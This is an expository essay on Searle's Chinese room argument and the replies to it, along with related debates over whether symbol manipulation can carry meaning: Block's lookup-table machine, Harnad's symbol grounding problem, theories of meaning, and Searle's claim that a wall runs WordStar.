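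The group nevertheless used the word "understand" freely. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, wrote that SAM could use scripts "to understand". In a later chapter, *Plans*, they conceded that nobody could write a script for every situation, but held that SAM could understand any story made only of scripts it had. Schank explained in 1978 that by "understand" he meant building a causal chain representing the story's events. SAM did understand its stories in that sense, but Searle wanted to know whether it understood them as people do.

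### The man in the room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, illustrated Schank's work with two stories about hamburgers. In one, a man's hamburger arrives badly burnt, and he storms out without paying or tipping. In the other, a man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip. Neither story mentions eating, but people who hear them will say that only the pleased man ate his hamburger. Schank's programs could give answers of this kind. A believer in strong AI would say that such a machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. Searle was careful not to attribute these views to Schank.

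Searle tested them by imagining himself doing the computer's work. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. Someone gives him a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by shape. He then receives a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program and the symbols he hands back answers.

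Searle's work in the room might resemble SAM's method for answering "why" questions. Suppose the first batch includes a chart of Chinese phrases on three levels. Under one rule, when a slip begins with a certain group of shapes, Searle must find the remaining shapes in the chart and copy out the phrase above them. The opening group means "why", the remaining shapes mean "getting a menu", and the phrase above means "ordering". Searle would hand out a correct answer without knowing that the slip contained a question or that it was about food.

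In time Searle becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from those of a native speaker. He answers questions about English stories equally well because he knows the language, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing either, since it has nothing he lacks in the room.

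Searle was more cautious about whether programs explain human understanding. He admitted that he had not ruled out that his understanding of English was just more symbol manipulation, and claimed only that nobody had given a reason to believe it was. He also granted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood stories in French less well than in English, and in German less well still. But he insisted that a computer's understanding of its stories was "zero".

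The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several forerunners of the Chinese room. In the early eighteenth century, Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor inside would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program in plain English that a person could carry out without knowing how to play chess. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to one another. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, and the hero concludes that simulated thinking is not thinking. Unlike Leibniz's visitor, Searle does the processing himself and can report whether he understands.

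### What the argument leaves alone

Searle accepted weak AI, and he also accepted that machines can think, since people are machines of a kind and obviously think. He thought a man-made machine with a nervous system like ours could think too, and perhaps so could one with a different chemistry, just as Martians might have minds without brains like ours. He even allowed that a digital computer can think, if the term covers anything that can be described as running a program, since brains fit that description. He denied only that running the right program is enough by itself for understanding.

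In Searle's view, understanding depends on causal powers of the brain, much as making milk depends on the biochemistry of the body. He did not say which powers these were. Some critics answered that engineers would one day build devices that had them, whatever they were, and that this would count as artificial intelligence. Searle called this the "many mansions reply" and did not object to it, but he rightly pointed out that it gave up the claim he was attacking.

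The Stanford Encyclopedia reduces his narrow argument to two premises. It is easier to see where critics disagree if the argument has more steps:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to whatever runs it.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could run that program by hand.
3. That person would still understand no Chinese.
4. If that person understands no Chinese, nothing else in the room does.
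5. So the program can run without producing any understanding of Chinese, and strong AI is false.

Searle's article appeared together with 27 comments from other researchers. The main replies, including some that came later, dispute different parts of the argument:

| Reply | What its defenders dispute |
|---|---|
| Systems | Step 4: the whole system understands Chinese |
| Virtual mind | Step 4: the running program creates a separate mind that understands |
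| Robot | Whether the conclusion extends to a computer with sensors and a body |
| Brain simulator | Step 4, when the program copies a Chinese speaker's brain |
| Other minds | Step 4, because behaviour is the evidence we use for everyone else |
| Unreliable intuition | The support for steps 3 and 4 |
| Speed | Step 2 in practice, and our judgement about step 4 |

### The memorised rulebook

Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man understands no Chinese. They compare him to a computer's central processor. He is one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and they argue that the whole system understands Chinese.

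Searle answered by having the man memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The entire system is now inside him, and he still has no idea which Chinese word means "hamburger". If he doesn't understand Chinese, Searle argued, the system can't either, because it is only a part of him. He also thought it absurd to say that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the man together with some bits of paper does.

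The philosopher Jack Copeland found a flaw in the rejoinder. A part of a person may be able to do something that the person cannot. In his example, modules in the brain solve tensor equations when someone catches a cricket ball, but few cricketers could solve such equations themselves. So a system inside the man could understand Chinese even if he does not. David Cole and Ned Block add that the man with the memorised rulebook would be like a case of multiple personality, with one person who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese.

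Searle had considered a version of this idea in 1980 and replied that the two subsystems would not be remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". This accurately describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols. But the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese subsystem knows anything more, so Searle could not assume the answer.

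Searle also argued that the systems reply implies that minds are everywhere. A stomach takes something in, transforms it and produces an output, so one could describe it as processing information and therefore as understanding. But strong AI attributes understanding to systems that run the right program, and a program for answering questions in Chinese is very different from anything a stomach does. Searle answered that an observer could interpret food as information too. This answer depends on his view that such information exists only in an observer's interpretation.

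The systems reply therefore shows that Searle's argument fails as a proof, because step 4 does not follow from step 3 and his rejoinder does not fix this. But the reply does not establish that the system understands. The only evidence that it does is the quality of its answers, and Searle was right that his critics could not assume good answers were sufficient evidence when that was the point in dispute.

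### One program, two speakers

In 1980 Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested that the one who understands might be an agent distinct from both the man and the whole system. On this view, now known as the virtual mind reply, a running program can create a new agent, as a video game creates characters. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a dull one who speaks only English, though neither description fits the console itself.

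Cole developed the idea by asking what a real conversation with the room would involve. Schank's programs answered a few questions about other people's meals, but a program that could pass for a person would have to talk about itself. People outside might ask in Chinese how tall it is, what it had for breakfast or what it thinks of Mao. The answers would not describe Searle or express his opinions, and his memories and beliefs would play no part in producing them, so if anyone understands the questions, it is someone else.

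Cole then supposed that a single program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language express different memories and beliefs, and in each the speaker denies knowing the other language. If there are minds behind these answers, there must be two, because one mind cannot both know Korean and not know it. Two minds cannot both be identical to the one man, or to the one system that runs the program. Since nothing favours one mind over the other, neither is the man or the system.

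This argument also exposes a problem in Searle's definition of strong AI, which says that a suitably programmed computer really *is* a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that, taken literally, this definition implies that some minds weigh six pounds and have stereo speakers, because some computers do. Someone who believes in virtual minds can reject the claim that the computer is a mind and say that it produces one.

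One objection is that a novelist can invent two characters with incompatible memories without creating two minds. Cole's case differs in that the man in the room understands neither speaker, whereas the novelist understands what both characters say. Searle would answer that the understanding belongs to the programmers and to those who read the answers. The physicist Roger Penrose objected more directly, imagining a room the size of India with its people doing the processing. He found it implausible that their work would produce a disembodied understanding without affecting anyone's awareness.

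Penrose's verdict is an intuition about a very strange case and carries no more weight than the opposite intuition. Cole shows that if running the program creates understanding, that understanding need not belong to the man. Searle could then accurately report from inside the room that he understands no Chinese, even though the program had created understanding. The philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote that Searle had never adequately answered this criticism. Cole's argument leaves open whether a program does create a mind.

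### A camera and a body

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, made or eaten one. Defenders of the robot reply grant that a computer shut in a room would not know what a hamburger is. They propose installing the computer in a robot with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, so that it could learn about hamburgers as a child does.

Searle responded by imagining the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach him now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms and legs, but he does not know this. To him, the camera feed is just more symbols to look up, and he learns no Chinese from it. He also observed that his critics had conceded that understanding requires causal relations with the outside world as well as symbol manipulation. The robot reply therefore fails as a defence of strong AI in his narrow sense. But many of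 its proponents cared more about whether a computer could ever understand, so this failure mattered little to them.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who believed that thinking is computation, replied in 1980 that Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, not that every link is wrong. As with the virtual mind, the man's ignorance may also be irrelevant, because any understanding might not be his. If someone asked the robot in Chinese what it saw, it might name an old friend, while Searle, reached by telephone, would describe the same four walls. Nobody would charge Searle with a crime if the robot destroyed part of a city.

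By 1991 Fodor had changed his objection and now denied step 2, arguing that in a running program each symbol must directly cause the next step, with no person in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism of his argument. He had a point, because a clerk who works through a calculation by hand follows the same procedure as a machine that does it. Fodor therefore needed a reason to say that only the machine is running the program.

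The rest of the exchange is a dispute over what gives words their meaning. If words get their meaning from the right causal links to things, a robot could have those links whether or not someone inside it knows about them. Searle thought meaning had to be present to a conscious subject, and on that view a camera supplies only more symbols. The thought experiment cannot settle which theory is right, because both sides describe the man's situation in the same way and draw different conclusions from it.

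### Water pipes and artificial neurons

Schank's scripts did not resemble a brain, so some critics proposed a program that would simulate every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story and answering questions about it. The machine would then be no different from the speaker at the level of nerve firings. Anyone who denied that the machine understood the story would seem to have to deny that the speaker understood it.

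Searle called this an odd proposal for a believer in strong AI, since the theory's appeal was that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then replaced the symbols in the room with water pipes. The man looks up in an English rulebook which valves to open and close, and each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons. When he has turned all the right valves, a Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. Just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, he argued, the pipes copy the pattern of the neurons' firings but lack the brain's power to produce understanding.

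Searle's simulated rainstorm, which gets nothing wet, is a fair warning that a simulation can lack properties of the original, but it does not show that a simulated mind lacks understanding. An artificial heart copies what a heart does, and it really pumps blood. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes that a simulation has a property of the original if that property depends only on how the parts are organised. Wetness depends on more than that. Functionalists think understanding depends only on organisation, and Searle disagrees, so he assumes his side of the dispute when he compares understanding to rain.

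The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the version with pipes also changes the evidence. In the original room, Searle could say from his own point of view that he understood nothing. Nobody can report how things seem to a system of pipes, so the reader has to judge from outside, like the visitor to Leibniz's mill. Someone who walked around inside an enlarged brain would also see only chemicals passing between cells. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would therefore show that brains do not understand either.

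Cole reversed the example by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious, knew what it was doing and wrongly refused to believe that its work helped to produce a mind that understood English. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who study the brain, made a similar point in 1990 about many workers operating in parallel, each doing as little as a neuron does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle answered by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers and saying it was obvious that they did not understand Chinese, individually or together. He is surely right about the individuals, but his claim about the group needs an argument, because what is true of the parts may not be true of the whole.

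In his 1980 comment, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a harder case for Searle, in which surgeons replace a person's brain cells one by one with circuits that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. The person would go on talking as before. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, the person would eventually stop meaning anything by the words. In a variant in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a patient named Otto receives artificial neurons that Searle operates by radio from the room. Otto's speech and movements never change, because each artificial neuron behaves like the one it replaces.

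Otto's understanding could survive the surgery, in which case neurons are not essential to it. It could vanish when the surgeons replace one particular cell, although nothing distinguishes that cell from the others. Or it could fade gradually while Otto continues to say fluently that he understands everything. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, reports that Searle accepted something close to this last possibility. Searle granted that a silicon device might match all of a brain's inputs and outputs in real time, but held that this would be no reason to think it understood.

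Searle can accept this without contradiction, but he must then also accept that Otto would be wrong about his own mind and that neither Otto nor his doctors could find out. Chalmers considers such a loss implausible if the organisation of the brain stays the same. Someone who already believes that understanding depends on biology may accept it. The brain simulator exchange ends in a disagreement between functionalism and Searle's biological view, and the water pipe example gives no independent reason to prefer the biological view.

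Searle also discussed a combination of the replies, in which a robot behaves just like a person and has a computer in its head simulating a whole human brain. He agreed that people would be unable to resist crediting such a robot with a mind. But he thought they would stop, and see the robot as an ingenious dummy, once they learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols he could not read. This prediction may be correct, but it does not show that the reaction would be justified, because learning that a friend's speech comes from the mindless activity of neurons is not a reason to think that the friend understands nothing.

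### Evidence about other minds

We judge that other people understand Chinese from what they say and do. Some critics asked on what grounds we could refuse to draw the same conclusion about a computer that passes the same tests. Searle replied that his argument concerned what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. He said that understanding cannot consist in computation and its output, because those can occur without understanding.

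The distinction is sound. A perfect forgery may fool every expert and still not be a genuine painting. But Searle's reason, that computation and its output can occur without understanding, is what the room was supposed to prove. Critics who reject step 4 will reject that reason too, so his answer to them begs the question.

Searle thought animals such as dogs have minds because we cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise and can see that they are made of similar stuff to us. These reasons work for dogs but give little guidance about Martians, which he allowed might have minds too. Dennett raised the same difficulty about humans. Searle called it an empirical fact that human brains produce understanding, but each person can observe this only in their own case. Perhaps, Dennett suggested, left-handed people's brains merely imitate understanding. Asking them would not help, since on Searle's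 account a Chinese room could give the same answers. Searle can reasonably reply that left-handers have the same kind of brain as everyone else, but this does not tell him how to test a silicon brain. Dennett found it strange to call a question empirical when no shared evidence could bear on it.

Evolution raises a related puzzle, because natural selection works on what animals do. If a creature without understanding could behave in every way like one with it, selection could not favour understanding for its own sake. Searle could answer that understanding may be how brains happen to produce intelligent behaviour, even if other mechanisms could produce it too, just as birds fly by flapping their wings although aeroplanes use engines.

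Herbert Simon, the AI pioneer whose forecasts Dreyfus had attacked, took a middle position in a 2002 paper with Eisenstadt. They agreed with Searle that a program which passes for a person does not necessarily understand. But they thought a program could meet the ordinary criteria for understanding, and they argued that some already did. This is a reasonable use of the other minds reply. Behaviour can be good evidence of understanding without proving it. The Chinese room is a claim about what is possible, so it does not show how strong the evidence is in an actual case.

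### Intuition and the speed of thought

Block complained in 1980 that Searle's argument got its force from intuitions that certain things do not think. Such intuitions have often been wrong. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, recalled a science fiction story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and cannot believe that meat thinks. Pinker also suspected that Searle was only exploring when English speakers will use the word "understand", which would not settle any scientific question.

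The complaint applies more to step 4 than to step 3. Step 3 rests on more than a feeling. If someone asked the man in English whether the customer had eaten his hamburger, he could not say, although he had just answered the same question in Chinese. This makes it hard to accept Larry Hauser's argument that the man might understand Chinese unconsciously, and that Searle was wrong to move from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing". Step 4 is much weaker, because readers must judge at a glance what a huge and unfamiliar system can do.

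The speed of the room may distort that judgement. Dennett cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A man who carried out one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the brain's activity. Readers who picture someone leafing through a rulebook and passing out an answer are imagining something very different from running such a program by hand.

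Dennett wrote that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, since a creature that cannot work out what matters in time to act on it will not survive. He imagined two machines running the same program, one a million times slower than the other, so that it would take more than eleven days to do what the faster one did in a second. He was prepared to say that the fast machine literally had a mind, because it could steer a body through the world, and that the slow one did not. He thought that only living tissue might turn out to be fast enough. This resembles Searle's view, except that Dennett valued the tissue for its speed, while Searle credited it with a power to produce understanding that need not show in behaviour.

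Pinker argued that the room misleads people because it works so slowly. He borrowed a comparison from the Churchlands. Someone who waves a magnet by hand produces electromagnetic waves that oscillate too slowly to see, but would be wrong to infer that light does not consist of electromagnetic waves. Similarly, even if a computation is understanding at full speed, it might not look like understanding when slowed down enormously.

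Maudlin was not convinced that speed matters to thought. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Dennett's argument partly supports this, since he says a mind could run a hundred times slower without loss if the world were also a hundred times slower. This suggests that a slow mind would be useless in a fast world, but its thoughts would still have meaning. The speed objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a quick verdict on the room, but it does not show that the room, or a faster machine, understands Chinese.

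Dennett suspected that the room persuades readers because they imagine being the man, notice that they would have no feeling of understanding, and take this to settle the matter. He thought Searle had confused the claim that symbol manipulation cannot produce meaning with the claim that it cannot produce *awareness* of meaning. In a later exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, Dennett complained that Searle had not addressed any of his specific criticisms since 1982.

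Searle defended the link between understanding and consciousness by holding, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the mind consists of conscious experiences, so the first-person point of view is the right one to take. But the man in the room can report only on his own experience, and a virtual mind or a larger system would have a different point of view, if it had one at all. Anyone who thinks a system could understand Chinese without conscious experience has even less reason to treat the man's report as decisive.

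## Whether symbol processing can carry meaning, 1981 to 2002

In 1984 Searle made the Chinese room part of a wider argument about why no program could ever understand anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it three premises, which amount to this:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Having the syntax is not the same as having the semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
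4. So a program is not the same as a mind, and is not enough to produce one.

The first premise is about how programmers specify programs. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, pointed out that a rule for printing and erasing 0s and 1s works the same way whatever the digits stand for. Critics mostly agreed, but the philosopher Georges Rey denied that the symbols must therefore be meaningless. A payroll program's rules may never mention money, yet the numbers it adds are somebody's wages. Searle would answer that they are wages only to the people who use the program.

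The second premise is that thoughts have intentionality, which few philosophers dispute. Some of Searle's opponents said that the brain also contains only syntax, but most of his critics wanted to explain mental contents rather than deny that they exist.

Most of the dispute is therefore about the third premise. Searle could support it with the Chinese room and also with formal logic, where the rules do not give the symbols a meaning. A logician has to assign one separately, for example by letting P stand for "it is raining". Unlike marks on paper, a computer's symbols are physical states that make things happen.

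### Recipes and cakes

Dennett remarked that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add. It has to run to do anything, and a running computer is a physical object in which voltages cause other voltages. Chalmers made the point with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false because following a recipe involves an oven and ingredients as well as a text. Similarly, a machine running a program may have meaning even if the program by itself has none.

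Searle had already considered an appeal to hardware in 1990. Real computers give off heat and humming noises, and he saw no logical reason why one could not also give off consciousness. But any such effect would come from the machine's physical features, which believers in strong AI say do not matter. He argued that they have to choose between those features and formal symbols, which have no physical powers.

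Functionalists prefer a third option. A machine runs a program only if its states cause one another in a certain pattern. The pattern is causal, so it is more than syntax, but it is not tied to one material, since silicon chips and water pipes can share it. The parody shows that Searle's conclusion about running machines does not follow from a premise about programs, but it does not show that such a pattern is enough for a mind. A recipe calls for flour and butter, and nobody could make a cake by following it with sand, whereas a program leaves the material open. If minds, like cakes, need particular ingredients, Searle could still be right.

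### The luminous room

*Scientific American* published Searle's 1990 article alongside a reply by Paul and Patricia Churchland. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agreed with him that the room does not understand Chinese. But they thought that his third premise, which he now called an axiom, did about 90 percent of the work of the conclusion and that he had no right to assume it. They constructed a parallel argument about light:

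| | Searle on minds | The Churchlands' parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Programs are formal | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Axiom 2 | Minds have contents | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Axiom 3 | Syntax is not enough for semantics | Forces are not enough for luminance |
| Conclusion | Programs are not enough for minds | Electricity and magnetism are not enough for light |

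Suppose a critic had offered the second argument soon after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support axiom 3, the critic describes a man waving a magnet in a dark room, the example that Pinker later borrowed, and points out that the room stays pitch black. Maxwell could reply that the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, but the critic would answer that speed is irrelevant. Maxwell could then only insist that axiom 3 begs the question and that physicists should keep comparing light with electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands recommended that AI researchers answer the same way. They argued that people know too little about how meaning arises to judge something impossible because they cannot imagine it.

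Searle rejected the comparison. He argued that physicists could discover how electromagnetic waves cause the effects of light, but that there is nothing similar left to discover about 0s and 1s, because their only power is to cause the next step in a program. He also argued directly for axiom 3. Suppose he gets bored in the room and treats the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window reads them as stock market predictions. He asked which meaning the system would then be "giving off".

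This example supports the axiom better than the original room does, because it shows what the symbols lack. Nothing in their shapes, or in the rules for combining them, makes them about food rather than chess. But symbols could still have meaning apart from an interpreter. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a photograph of Alan Turing is still a photograph of Turing, because of how it was made, even if someone mistakes him for another man. Similarly, if a machine's symbols have suitable causes, one interpretation of them could be right and the others wrong.

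### A gym full of clerks

The Churchlands had their own doubts about symbolic AI. Its programs took far longer to recognise objects than an animal's visual system does, even though signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. The Churchlands saw more promise in neural networks, which turn one pattern of activity into another through many connections at once. They argued that the Chinese room argument does not apply to such networks, even if Searle is right about symbolic programs, because the networks do not follow rules for manipulating symbols.

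Searle replied with the Chinese gym, a gymnasium full of English speakers who do the work of a network's units and connections. He added that any computation a parallel network performs can also be done one step at a time, so the man in the original room could run the network by himself. Searle was right about this, and researchers in 1990 usually ran their networks as programs on ordinary digital computers. If axiom 3 rules out understanding in every program, it rules out understanding in those networks too.

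The gym itself is less persuasive. Churchland and Churchland calculated that a faithful copy of a brain would need one person for each of 10¹¹ neurons and a child to run messages along each of the roughly 1,000 connections per neuron. The total is 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. They thought it natural to assume that such an enormous, slow brain would think. Searle allowed that it might have mental features that the people in it lacked, but said the computation could not be responsible for them, since one man could perform the same computation without understanding. That reply relies on the original room argument, including the disputed step from the man's lack of understanding to the system's.

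Searle then restated his earlier claim about the brain's causal powers as a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. He said anything else that causes a mind must have powers at least equal to a brain's, just as an electric engine must be as powerful as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. The Churchlands asked which powers he meant. Brains can also rot and harbour viruses, and the Churchlands said that requiring an artificial mind to have all of a brain's powers would be like requiring an aeroplane to lay eggs. They cited an artificial retina and an artificial inner ear that the engineer Carver Mead and his colleagues had built from electronic circuits. The devices used none of the chemistry of nerve cells, but their output closely resembled that of the real organs. They did not see or hear anything, so they are evidence about how sensory signals can be processed, not about understanding.

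### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave a different reason to distrust good answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he argued against the view that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He regarded Turing's test as an influential definition of this kind. He described a machine that has this ability but, in his judgement, no intelligence.

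In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which the second speaker's remarks all make sense. To keep the answers consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the judge types. Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand.

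Nobody could build this machine. Take an exchange of about 20 tokens, such as "What did you have for breakfast?" "Toast and coffee, as usual. Why do you ask?" With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of that length is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store a whole exchange, the full list would need the atoms of about 95 trillion such universes. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even without them the list becomes too long to store as exchanges get longer. If just 100 tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, exchanges of 40 tokens. Block estimated that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences. He suggested saving space by storing a single reply to each thing the judge might say, but there are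 50,000²⁰ possible pairs of ten-token remarks from the judge.

Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he opposed is a claim about what intelligence *is*, which one conceivable counterexample refutes. He also gave the more ordinary example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until someone notices that he is copying each one's moves against the other. Learning how he produced the moves changes our opinion of him, although the moves stay the same. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing behind it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

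One possible answer is to add the condition that an intelligent system must avoid an explosive growth in the number of possibilities it searches. Newell and Simon had described avoiding such growth as the task of intelligence. Block pointed out that anyone who adds this condition has accepted psychologism, because the condition concerns how the system works. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. But Block designed the machine to respond as sensibly as a person in any test of a given length, which is a difficulty for this reply.

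Block's case does not count against programs in general. He thought engineers might one day make an intelligent machine by giving it ways to learn and solve problems, and that its intelligence would be its own. He also thought Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. His table lacked a certain "richness" of processing, and he admitted he could not say exactly what that was.

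The case also does not show that any system people can build is unintelligent. A machine of ordinary size that converses well for an hour on any subject cannot be looking up whole conversations, because the table would be too large. It must work out at least some of its replies, though it could do so in a shallow way. Block discussed ELIZA, a 1960s program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Block suspected that a few stored conversations combined with tricks like these might do as well as most people in a test. Researchers therefore have to examine a machine to find out how it produces its replies.

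### The Chinese-Chinese dictionary

Even a machine with rich internal processing might have symbols that mean nothing to it. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could have meaning within the system itself, rather than only through the people who interpret them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to.

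A very small English dictionary has the same problem:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| big | large |
| large | big |
| person | human |
| human | person |
| giant | big person |

Dictionary definitions are circular, so a reader must learn some words from outside the dictionary. Someone who has learned "big" and "person" by seeing big things and meeting people, for example, can then work out other words defined with them. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) applied this idea to digital dictionaries, treating them as networks of words that define other words. The aim was to find a set of words from which a reader could learn all the rest through definitions.

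Harnad proposed to supply those first words through the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his scheme, in which a system needs to tell inputs apart and identify them. Iconic representations, which resemble what the senses receive, let the system judge whether two animals look alike. Categorical representations keep only the features that distinguish a kind, which lets the system recognise a horse. A neural network could learn these features, and the system could attach the word "horse" to the resulting representation. Once it had "horse" and "stripes", it could learn from words alone that a zebra looks like a striped horse.

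The proposal resembles the robot reply, but Harnad wanted the sensory representations to help govern how the system uses its symbols, which takes more than attaching a camera to a computer. The system's use of its symbols would then no longer depend only on their arbitrary shapes. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) holds that Searle left his readers to explain how a system could understand when its central symbol manipulator does not. Harnad's scheme is a serious attempt to explain how symbols connect to things, but he did not offer it as an explanation of consciousness. By 2012 he was arguing that a robot with grounded symbols would still lack the feeling of understanding.

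*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad's criticism applied only to symbolic AI, while Searle's also covered neural networks. Language models are neural networks, as Harnad's solution required, but they learn mostly from text, and his dictionary example suggests that text is not enough.

### Two families of theories of meaning

Harnad's dictionary assumes that links between symbols cannot give them meaning. Some philosophers disagree. According to conceptual role theories, a state gets its meaning from its links to other states in the same system. Causal theories say that the meaning comes from links to things in the world, and historical versions add that the links must have come about in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the example of a state that represents kiwis:

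| Theory | Why the state means "kiwi" | What a computer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role | It is linked to states for "bird", "flightless" and so on | The right internal organisation |
| Causal | It has the right causal connection to kiwis | Suitable links to the world, perhaps through sensors |
| Historical | It acquired the job of indicating kiwis through learning or evolution | The right past as well as the right links |

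None of these theories requires neurons, so under any of them a computer could in principle have states with meaning. The computer would not have to be aware of that meaning.

A conceptual role theory can explain why "kiwi" and "flightless bird" are different ideas even for someone who has met only one kind of flightless bird, the kiwi. But the same pattern of links between ideas may fit more than one subject, as Searle's chess example suggests. Defenders can include images of kiwis among the links, but then the theory starts to rely on the senses. On the strict version, which leaves out such images, a computer that had received only text could mean something by its words.

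Causal theories can easily explain why the state is about kiwis and not chess, since kiwis cause it. They have more trouble explaining mistakes. If a hedgehog rustling in the dark also triggers the state, it is unclear why the machine has wrongly reported a kiwi instead of correctly reporting "a kiwi or a hedgehog". A historical theory can explain the mistake by saying that learning gave the state the function of indicating kiwis, which it fails to perform when a hedgehog triggers it.

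The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state's meaning depends on its history, and he concluded that the states of most machines have no meaning. He compared them to counterfeit money, which may look perfect but has the wrong origin. His view also implies that Swampman, an exact copy of a person formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, would talk like the original but have no beliefs. This is hard to accept about a creature physically identical to someone who has beliefs. The theory is more favorable to machines that learn, because learning could give their states the right kind of history.

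*Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) combines these theories. Block complained that people who study meaning rarely say which aspects of it they are trying to explain, so it is hard to tell how far they disagree. The kiwi example supports his complaint, since internal links seem well suited to explaining how someone reasons about kiwis, and external links to explaining why the reasoning is about those birds.

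### A wall that runs WordStar

Searle accepted neither kind of theory, and around 1990 he began to doubt his own first premise, which took for granted that a computer really has a syntax. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he called this a mistake and argued that something is a computer only relative to someone who treats it as one.

Searle compared computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect, so only some materials will work. A computer needs only states that someone can count as 0s and 1s, and writers on the subject had proposed building one from pigeons, or from cats, mice and cheese. Searle argued that everything is a computer by that definition. He said the molecules in the wall behind him moved in so many ways that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. He therefore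 thought the claim that the brain is a digital computer had no clear sense, and so was not even false.

Chalmers, Block and the philosopher John Haugeland replied that matching one pattern is not enough to count as running a program. When a computer runs WordStar, pressing K puts a K on the screen, and pressing J instead would have put a J there. Someone can label the movements in a wall so that they match one session of typing, but nothing in the wall ensures that a different keystroke would have produced the corresponding result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Block rejected Searle's arguments in 2002 but granted that they had sharpened our understanding of how intentionality relates to computation.

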